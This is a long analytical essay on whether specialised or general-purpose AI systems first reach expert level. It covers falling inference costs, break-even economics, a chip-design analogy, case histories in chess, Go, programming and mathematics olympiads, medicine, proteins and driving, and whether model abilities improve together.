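Routing tasks between small and large models has become a common recommendation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, advises developers to use small models by default and larger ones for complex reasoning, judgements that affect safety, and combining information from very long documents. Such a system needs the general model for tasks at the limit of what AI can do. When it sets a record, we need to check which model solved the hard cases before counting the record as a success for specialised systems.

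### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The break-even table shows that the comparison depends heavily on the price of the general system, which has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell on three well-known AI tests between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available token prices. The rates below are for the models that offered the best combinations of price and score.

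| Test | Price divided by, per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME practice exams) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A number below 1 means that the price rose, so the software data, which include only 13 observations, are compatible with no progress. Prices also fell at very different rates depending on the score. On the science test, they fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the worst.

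Better algorithms were the largest cause of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they cut prices about threefold a year, and that better hardware and competition contributed less. To separate these causes, they looked at open-weight models, which can't carry a large markup because anyone can run them. On the science test, many of the cheap and mid-range models were also open-weight, while closed models made the fewest errors. Most of the cheap alternatives to a leading general model were therefore other general models.

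Other estimates vary more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in cost at very roughly five to ten times a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Tokens had become more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* found a much faster fall on two programming tests, equivalent to 64-fold a year.

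All these figures may exaggerate how much the price of useful work has fallen. Epoch AI notes that small distilled models tend to do better on tests than elsewhere and seem more brittle. Discounts could bias the figures the other way. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, points out that large customers can pay less than the list price, so if discounts grew, prices fell faster than the index shows.

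### What a falling price does to a specialist

Suppose the general system's price starts at $4.10 per task and falls tenfold at the end of each year, while the specialist's stays at $0.07. A company with one million tasks a year saves $4.03 million in the first year and $0.34 million in the second. After that it saves nothing, because the general system costs only $0.04 per task. The company never recovers its $10 million, which would take about 2.3 million tasks a year.

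Specialised systems also get cheaper. Cursor charged $3.50 per million input tokens for Composer 1.5 in February 2026 and, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*, $0.50 for its successor, Composer 2. When someone releases a better base model, a company can build its next version on that model and reuse the examples it collected for the last one.

A company that updates its specialised system has to pay for training each time, and the saving per task shrinks even if the system keeps its relative advantage. If both prices fall tenfold a year, the general system remains about 59 times as expensive, but the saving per task drops from $4.03 to $0.40 and then to $0.04. To recover $10 million a year spent on new versions, the company needs 2.5 million tasks in the first year, 25 million in the second and about 250 million in the third. Cheaper training would lower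 these numbers. Demand may also grow as prices fall. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that demand has been growing fast enough to increase total spending on AI.

The September 2026 price competition that Mills describes was among general-purpose models, and a specialised system competes with all of them at once. OpenAI released new models that cost top business customers half as much as earlier versions. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had promoted Grok 4.7 for its low price relative to performance, but OpenAI and Anthropic removed much of that advantage within 24 hours.

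In computer security, Microsoft's field, a cheap general alternative may take a little longer to arrive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones there by six to seven months. If that gap persists, a company that launches a specialised security system has about half a year before anyone can download a general model that matches the closed models available at launch.

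### The same choice in computer chips

Chip designers have faced this choice for decades. A general-purpose processor can run any program, while a specialised chip does a few kinds of calculation faster and with less power. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) explains why general-purpose processors dominated for so long and why specialised ones then became more common.

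Household electric motors became more specialised over time. In 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. The Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal motor for $11.50 that could drive several household machines. If motors had improved as fast as computer chips later did, one design might eventually have been powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan. But motors improved slowly, and manufacturers now put a different one in each appliance.

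For chips, Thompson and Spanuth compare buying one specialised chip with spending the same money on a series of general-purpose chips that get better each time. The specialised chip is the better choice if

P_s / P_u ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

P_s is the specialised chip's performance, P_u is the general chip's performance at the start, and λ is the general chip's yearly improvement per dollar. T is how many years' supply of general chips the user could buy for the price of one specialised chip. The right-hand side is the general chips' average performance over those years, relative to the first chip's. It grows with both λ and T, so fast progress and an expensive specialised chip both favour general-purpose chips.

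Whether a specialised chip is cheaper depends on how many chips share the cost of the design. Thompson and Spanuth assume that the design costs $30 million, that each chip costs $50 to make, and that a new general chip comes out every four years. They then calculate how many specialised chips a buyer needs before specialising becomes cheaper.

| Specialised chip is faster by | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
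|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

General-purpose chips improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. This slowdown made specialised chips attractive for much smaller markets, even though their initial advantage over general-purpose chips hadn't grown.

The figures for slow progress are too low to take literally. With a tenfold speed-up and 27,000 chips, each specialised chip costs so much that T is about 46 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long. This affects the exact thresholds more than the direction of the result.

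The same lesson applies to AI models, which in 2026 were still improving far faster than chips ever did. A general technology that improves 48% a year takes about ten years to make up a 59-fold disadvantage in performance per dollar. With the price of a fixed AI capability falling five- to tenfold a year, this takes 21 to 30 months. Specialised models would therefore need a large advantage or very many users to be worth building. If progress in general models slowed, specialising would be worthwhile for many more tasks, and each specialised model would keep its advantage for longer.

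Moving to a specialised chip usually means rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate costs about $11 per line. For a program of 100,000 lines, this adds roughly $1 million to the cost of switching, and the same cost later discourages users from switching back. By contrast, a customer of a specialised language model can often switch by sending the same text to another model, so the provider may lose its customers if its price advantage disappears.

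Specialised chips could also make small specialised models cheaper to run. Manohararajah and Thangarasa have designed a chip that runs only one model architecture but can load different weights for different jobs. They estimate that it would use 690 times less energy per token than a B300 serving twelve users. Exstill has not manufactured the chip, and the estimate comes from its own simulations. If the estimate is roughly right, developers of small models for tasks such as screening messages would gain much more than developers of models too large to fit on the chip. But the chip would lose its value if a different model architecture became much better within a few years.

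### Possible first, affordable later

While the price of a fixed capability falls, the price of the best capability has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends are possible because developers use extra computation to reach higher scores. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the top score costs ten times as much as before. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

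Comparing such costs with wages gives a better idea of what is practical. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord calculated an hourly rate for AI agents from METR's data on software tasks. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its rate is $10 an hour. At the task length where each model was cheapest, the rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for the human engineers in the data.

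The hourly cost rose steeply as the tasks got longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 on tasks of two hours. On the longest tasks o3 could manage, about an hour and a half, it cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person, and failed half the time. Ord concludes that agents will be able to do long tasks some time before it makes economic sense to use them for that work, and that this delay may be growing.

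Ord considers the evidence only moderate. He suspects that METR's estimates of the prices of OpenAI's models were several times too high. His data also cover only models from 2024 and 2025. By September 2026, some leading developers were advertising new models that cost less to run than the ones they replaced, so prices at the frontier don't have to rise.

Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so had missed how quickly the same work becomes cheaper afterwards. Its example is an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

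Ord and Epoch AI are describing two parts of the same delay. If a system first does a task at price C, customers are willing to pay V, and the price falls by a factor of k each year, the wait is

log(C / V) / log(k) years

The cost of a task worth $500 that first costs $50,000 will fall to $500 in 2 years if prices fall tenfold a year, or in 2.9 years if they fall fivefold. Each tenfold increase in the starting price adds one year in the first case and 17 months in the second. If Ord is right that the hardest tasks first become possible at ever higher multiples of what a person would charge, the wait gets longer with each generation. But if prices fall as fast as Epoch AI thinks, even a very high starting price delays use by only a few years.

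There may not be enough chips for everyone, even at an acceptable price. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. A shortage would keep the leading models expensive and leave more room for cheaper systems, whether specialised or general.

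A specialist can make a task affordable sooner than a general model would. Suppose a general model first does a task for $50,000, customers would pay $500, and the general model's price falls tenfold a year. It would take two years to reach $500. If a company needs six months to distil a specialist that does the task for $100, most customers can use AI for the task 18 months earlier, even though the general model was the first system to do it.

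The company would earn $400 per order during those 18 months, so it would need 25,000 orders to recover a $10 million investment before the general model became a competitor. Many routine tasks in medicine, law and programming would easily bring in that many orders. If customers need the task only a few hundred times a year, nobody has a reason to build the specialised system, and the general model will be both the first system to do the task and the first to do it affordably.

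## In fields where AI reached expert level, which kind of system got there first?

The longest gap between specialised and general systems is in chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and 29 years later no general-purpose model could play at that level without running a chess program. But in olympiad programming, a general-purpose model reached the gold-medal standard before its developer's specialised system could do so under the contest's rules.

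The choice of human standard sometimes decides which kind of system came first.

### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2,500.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3, at its low effort setting, was rated only 758 against chess engines. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 23,000 games against a grandmaster rated 2,500. That estimate isn't reliable, because the benchmark's ratings may not match tournament ratings and the models also had to state their moves correctly in a conversation. But the gap is far too large for these problems to explain.

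*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, a Chess.com article on a 2025 tournament for general-purpose models, compared them to amateurs who sometimes made illegal moves or resigned for absurd reasons. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on its leaderboard, well above the Gemini 2.5 models. Despite this improvement, the best general-purpose models still played like novices or casual players in 2026.

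Language models can play chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama-type model, trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2,630, which makes it stronger than about 90% of grandmasters. The paper puts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at around 1,750, far above the score of the much newer o3 in *LLM CHESS*, so the way researchers present the game to a model matters a great deal. General-purpose models probably play badly in large part because their developers have little reason to train them for chess.

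In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess at grandmaster level and explains its moves. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), Queen contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network alone is rated 2,987 and Queen is rated 2,697, so by the Elo formula the network would score about 84% of the points in a match between them. When the researchers removed the network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is therefore a specialised system, in which the language model mostly puts the network's output into words.

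The human standard is also unusually low in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, only seems good because other people are worse, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly hard. If they are right, Deep Blue succeeded early partly because people are weak at chess, as well as because it was specialised. A specialised program would need much longer to beat people in a field where they are closer to the best possible performance.

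AI reached expert level later in Go than in chess because Go has too many possible moves for the methods of the 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, in March 2016. General-purpose models haven't come close to that level in Go either.

### One method, three players

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm. People often cite it as an early step towards general AI. It learns by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. Training then adjusts the network to better match the moves the search chose and the final results of the games. AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish over 100 games, and again over 1,000 games in 2018.

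But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. AlphaZero was a general method that produced three specialised systems. It lowered s, the cost of each new specialised system in the break-even formula, because engineers no longer had to collect expert knowledge for each game, though each game still needed its own training run.

The method also needs a way to try things out and score them automatically. The rules of a game provide this. DeepMind could later use the same algorithm for mathematics because a program can check proofs, but nobody has a comparable program for checking legal advice.

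### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

A few weeks before AlphaZero, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, a version of the same approach that played only Go. It reopened an argument between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Since 2008 they had disagreed about whether a single AI system could quickly surpass all others, an event they called "foom".

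Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. As he understood that view, progress should depend on knowledge built up in each field and on components from many specialised companies. AlphaGo Zero used neither. It was trained without the centuries of human Go knowledge, had one network where the earlier AlphaGo had two, and became superhuman after three days of self-play on four of Google's AI chips. Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, and Yudkowsky stressed that this happened without any program improving its own design. He accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, but argued that if even a narrow system could advance this fast through a simpler design, we shouldn't expect general systems to advance slowly and one field at a time.

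Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks in many fields. Sorting a list and fitting a line to data are two examples. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and its details matter more than its overall design. He also compared AlphaGo Zero to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. Two big advances in a row would have been stronger evidence.

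They were partly arguing about different things. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple learning method can make human knowledge unnecessary within one field. But because it mastered only one field, it is weak evidence about how a single system comes to master many.

Hanson said that the best evidence would be the actual complexity of the strongest *broad* systems. There were hardly any in 2017, but the general-purpose models of 2026 qualify. They repeat a fairly simple network design many times and don't contain a separate module for each profession, which favours Yudkowsky. But rivals have caught up quickly. Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, within months, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics in the same month. This fits Hanson's expectation that progress would be spread across many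 organisations.

### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 100 points each, with partial credit for solving easier versions called subtasks. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem. A gold medal required about 360 of the 600 points.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised and a general model on these six problems. The specialised one, o1-ioi, came from the general-purpose reasoning model o1. OpenAI gave it further training on programming and built a selection procedure by hand:

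1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
3. The procedure ranked the groups by predicted quality and test results.
4. It submitted the best-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the model would have scored 362, just enough for gold.

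OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 396 points. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking that engineers had designed for o1-ioi. For example, it would write a slow but simple program to check the answers of the fast program it was going to submit.

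Since o3 also had more training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the hand-built strategy. OpenAI also ran o3 after the contest, though it reports that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search found no leaked problems. Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show the same sequence. The general-purpose o1 was rated 1,673. Further training and the full selection procedure raised this to 2,214, and o3 reached 2,724 without the procedure.

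General-purpose models did even better in 2025. OpenAI entered several in the IOI's online track without training any specifically for the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). They finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. A simple program, helped by another model, chose which answers to submit. The best of the models had just reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics, and OpenAI used it unchanged for programming.

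That September, OpenAI's general-purpose models solved all 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the best university team solved 11. An OpenAI researcher said the company had neither trained a model nor built a special procedure for the contest (quoted in Willison, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams (Google DeepMind, 2025).

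Hand-built procedures still helped weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. It brought gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, to gold level on the 2025 IOI problems.

In 2026 a specialised system took the lead again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron-3-Ultra for programming contests and running it during the 2026 olympiad. The fine-tuned model scored 535 points out of 600, while the best human scored 498. To the researchers' knowledge, no AI system had outscored every contestant at this olympiad before. The model kept to the contestants'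 limits on time, submissions and internet access, but used up to 760 processors at once. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

Specialised training may explain less of this result than it appears to. The specialised system learned from solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model. On the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 scored 66% with one attempt, and the specialised system scored 59%. The specialised system beat the best human only with a procedure that generated hundreds of programs per problem, submitted ten at a time and used the scores to improve the next round. GLM-5.2 might have scored even higher with the same procedure, but Ficek and colleagues didn't report testing it that way.

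The smaller model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, is better evidence for specialisation. Training on contest problems raised its single-attempt score from 22% to 49%, slightly above the 46% scored by the original Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general-purpose model that uses 18 times as many parameters at a time.

### Olympiad mathematics

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems together solved four of the 2024 problems and scored 28 points, one point below the gold threshold.

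One of the two, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them using AlphaZero's algorithm, and trained on each verified proof. During the contest, it continued to train on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry. It solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version.

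People had to translate the problems for both systems, and some solutions took up to three days. Under the students' time limit, the score might well have been below silver. Without that limit, one more point would have made specialised systems the first to reach gold.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the original problems and produced its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, credited general-purpose methods rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

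How general these models were is open to dispute, and Bengio and colleagues describe both as specialised for mathematics. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that Google gave its model extra training in mathematical reasoning, along with a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. That makes Google's model a borderline case. The case for calling OpenAI's model general-purpose is stronger, because it did so well at the programming olympiad without modification.

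By 2026 the maths olympiad had become too easy to separate the best systems. Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). An investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four more models, including general-purpose ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored perfectly. The olympiad's organisers graded the answers from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, but AI agents based on Claude graded those from Das's four models, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

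### Finance and medicine

GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on financial tasks, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper on BloombergGPT. The tests consisted largely of tasks such as judging whether a headline was good news for a company. They had no agreed expert standard, so this case doesn't clearly show which kind of system reached expert level first.

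Medicine has a clearer test in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exams, for which about 60% is a typical pass mark. In the spring of 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored about 86%, which the company described as expert level. That November, researchers at Microsoft got about 90% from GPT-4 with no medical fine-tuning. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason before answering, and took the most common answer from several attempts with the options in different orders.

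The specialised model led by eight months at most, and it was a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2, one of Google's general-purpose models. By 2026 general-purpose models matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in many professional subjects, but those tests include all the relevant facts. A doctor has to gather the facts by deciding what to ask and examining the patient, and the MedQA results don't show which kind of system will do that well first.

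### Proteins and driving

Every two years, researchers test how well programs predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100. Scores around 90 are comparable to laboratory results. DeepMind designed the network for proteins and trained it on known structures and the sequences of related proteins.

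No general-purpose language model had publicly matched this by October 2026. Such a model can write the code to run AlphaFold and explain the result, just as it can run a chess engine. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to possible drugs. If we follow Bengio and colleagues and call it general-purpose, the general system came less than four years after the narrow one. But AlphaFold 3 can't answer a question in English or do anything outside molecular biology.

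Self-driving systems are usually compared with ordinary drivers, since no exam identifies expert ones. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In December 2023 it published a comparison covering about 7 million driverless miles, in which its cars had a far lower rate of crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo did the analysis itself, and its cars drove only where it had prepared the service.

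No general-purpose model had publicly met this standard by October 2026. Waymo has tried to get closer with EMMA, a research model it presented in 2024 that is built on Gemini and plans a car's route from camera images. EMMA could take in only a few images at a time, couldn't use the car's laser sensors, and needed a lot of computation. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so a model that reasons well but slowly is of little use for driving.

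### The dates side by side

| Field and standard | First specialised system | First general-purpose model | Lag | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: beat the world champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | none | 29 years so far | specialised engines far ahead |
| Go: beat a top professional | AlphaGo, March 2016 | none | 10 years so far | specialised programs far ahead |
| Proteins: close to laboratory accuracy | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | none | nearly 6 years so far | specialised programs ahead |
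| Driving: fewer injury crashes than people | Waymo, by December 2023 | none | nearly 3 years so far | specialised systems ahead |
| Medical exam questions: about 86% | Med-PaLM 2, spring 2023 | GPT-4, by November 2023 | 8 months at most | general models at expert level |
| Mathematics olympiad: silver, any time limit | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, July 2025 | 1 year | perfect scores |
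| Mathematics olympiad: gold | none earlier | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model, July 2025 | general first | perfect scores |
| Programming olympiad: gold, 50 submissions | none earlier | o3, by February 2025 | general first | both kinds past gold |
| Programming olympiad: beat every contestant | Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, August 2026 | none | 2 months so far | specialised system ahead |

The table leaves out BloombergGPT because its tests had no expert standard. The two mathematics rows are only one point apart but have opposite answers, so any count of wins for either kind of system depends heavily on which standards we include.

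### Is the lag getting shorter?

Much of the apparent drop in lags, from decades at the top of the table to months at the bottom, is due to when the specialised systems arrived. A field whose specialised system arrived in 2023 can't yet have a lag of ten years, and a general-purpose model couldn't have followed Deep Blue quickly because none existed in the 1990s.

A fairer count starts in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. On that count, general-purpose models have trailed specialised systems for about three and a half years in chess, Go and protein structure, and for nearly three in driving. In medical exams, mathematics and programming, they caught up within a year or were the first to reach the gold standard. The difference between fields is much clearer than any change over time.

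Programming allows a better test because it has several milestones. AlphaCode 2, a specialised system from December 2023, reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, and the general-purpose o1 reached the 89th about a year later. The specialised o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile in 2024, and the general-purpose o3 overtook it within months. The percentiles come from different sets of contests, so they are only roughly comparable, but the lag between specialised and general systems seems to have shortened. In 2026, a specialised system was the first to beat every contestant at the olympiad.

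This alternation is close to what Shah predicted, with structured systems first and single ones soon after. OpenAI's gold-level results are an exception, because o1-ioi didn't reach gold under the normal rules, even with its extra structure.

### Is it about text?

General-purpose models caught up first in fields where both the question and the answer are text. They are still behind where a system needs unusual data, as with proteins, or has to act quickly in the physical world, as with driving.

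Chess fits this pattern less well. It has a text notation, and the internet contains millions of games. *LLM CHESS* concludes that the models' strong reasoning in other subjects doesn't fully carry over to chess. But a language model trained on chess can play at grandmaster level, so the text format isn't the obstacle.

Developers' priorities probably explain part of the difference. Programs can check answers in mathematics and programming, and companies will pay for better code, so developers have trained general-purpose models intensively in both fields. Few customers need a chatbot that plays chess without an engine. Similarly, biologists may not need a general-purpose model to predict protein structures itself if it can run AlphaFold. If so, general systems could remain behind narrow ones in some fields indefinitely, and the lag would be weak evidence of how difficult the tasks are for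 them.

### Where the specialised systems came from

IBM built Deep Blue, and DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, without a general-purpose model. Waymo's cars also relied on a system designed for driving. No general-purpose model has yet matched these systems.

In the fields with short lags, most of the specialised systems relied on general ones. Google fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2, OpenAI trained o1-ioi from o1, and NVIDIA built its contest system from Nemotron-3-Ultra. AlphaProof drew on both kinds of system. Its method came from AlphaZero, and DeepMind used Gemini to prepare most of its practice problems. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model based on Gemini, but DeepMind trained that model from scratch on geometry.

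This helps explain why the lags are so short. A specialised system built from the latest general-purpose model can appear only once that model is fairly good at the task, so the next general-purpose model may need only a modest improvement to catch up. Med-PaLM 2's lead of a few months is therefore evidence that fine-tuning gives a head start, but not that medical AI can develop without general-purpose models.

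### Fields that suit specialised systems

These fields are a poor sample of cognitive work because they are all famous for impressive results by AI. Chess and Go have fixed rules and unlimited practice games. Protein prediction had a large public collection of solved examples and a regular contest with a clear score. DeepMind and IBM chose problems like these because a specialised system had a good chance of succeeding.

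Suppose an economy has 1,000 cognitive tasks, and specialised systems were the first to reach expert level in 50 of them. If journalists and researchers write mostly about those 50, someone who looks at ten well-known examples may find that specialised systems came first in all ten, even though they came first in only 5% of tasks.

The olympiads may be biased in the other direction. They have checkable answers and attract a lot of publicity, so developers of general-purpose models have good reasons to work on them. Developers are also more likely to announce a gold medal than a disappointing result.

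For a fairer sample, researchers could take descriptions of office jobs and draw 100 tasks from them at random, such as answering a complaint or preparing the minutes of a meeting. They would set an expert standard for each task and look for the first system of either kind to meet it. For many of these tasks, probably nobody has ever built a serious specialised system. On those tasks, a general-purpose model would be first as soon as it met the standard, even if a specialised system could have met it years earlier.

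## Do the abilities of one system rise together?

If general AI has to reach human level in every ability on a list, it arrives when the last ability does. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with people on ten mental faculties. A system that beats the median person on only nine of them still falls short on the tenth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads Hendrycks and colleagues' definition the same way, as requiring parity with people in every ability, so the systems they tested don't qualify.

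A forecaster therefore needs to know how far apart the ten dates are likely to be. That depends largely on whether the abilities improve together.

### The date of the last ability

Suppose ten abilities are each expected to arrive in ten years, with a standard deviation of four years. Each then has about a two-in-three chance of arriving between year 6 and year 14. General AI, which needs all ten, should take longer than ten years, because the last of ten uncertain dates is usually later than the average one.

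We can split the uncertainty about each date into two parts. One part affects all ten abilities equally, as a worldwide chip shortage would. The other affects a single ability, such as an unexpectedly hard problem in vision. The correlation between the dates, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. The common part moves every date but leaves the expected date at ten years. The separate parts have a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − ρ), and the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So

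expected last arrival = 10 + 4 × √(1 − ρ) × 1.54 years

With a minus sign instead of the first plus sign, the formula gives the expected first arrival.

| Correlation ρ | First ability arrives | Last ability arrives | Chance that all ten arrive by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.8 years | 16.2 years | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 6.9 years | 13.1 years | about 20% |
| 1 (all move as one) | 10 years | 10 years | 50% |

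I chose the ten years, the four years and the correlations for convenience, so these numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. A longer list of abilities also makes the last one arrive later. With 100 independent abilities, 1.54 becomes 2.51 and the last one arrives after 20 years. But dividing the same abilities more finely wouldn't by itself push back the forecast date for general AI, because the pieces of one ability would be more closely correlated.

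The formula also assumes that all ten abilities are equally hard. If one is much harder, it can affect the date of general AI far more than the correlation among the others does. Suppose nine abilities are expected to take ten years and the tenth is expected to take 20. General AI is then expected in 20 years if the dates are perfectly correlated, and only about half a year later if they are independent.

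### One factor behind many test scores

The usual evidence that abilities rise together is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

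If two tests are measured on the same scale and correlated at 0.6, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80% of the variation, but it would account for 50% even if the tests were unrelated. A large share is therefore less impressive when there are few tests.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 pre-trained language models, using tests that included general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

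Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose by about the same amount for every tenfold increase in training compute. The factor therefore at least partly measures how much training a model has had. Ruan and colleagues also used it to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5.

Those models are now old, and the number of factors depends on the data. Ruan and colleagues cite a study by Ilić in which one factor explained 85% of the performance on two leaderboards, and one by Burnell and others in which three factors explained 82% of the variation on another collection of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* uses this conflict to argue that researchers first need tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to develop for people.

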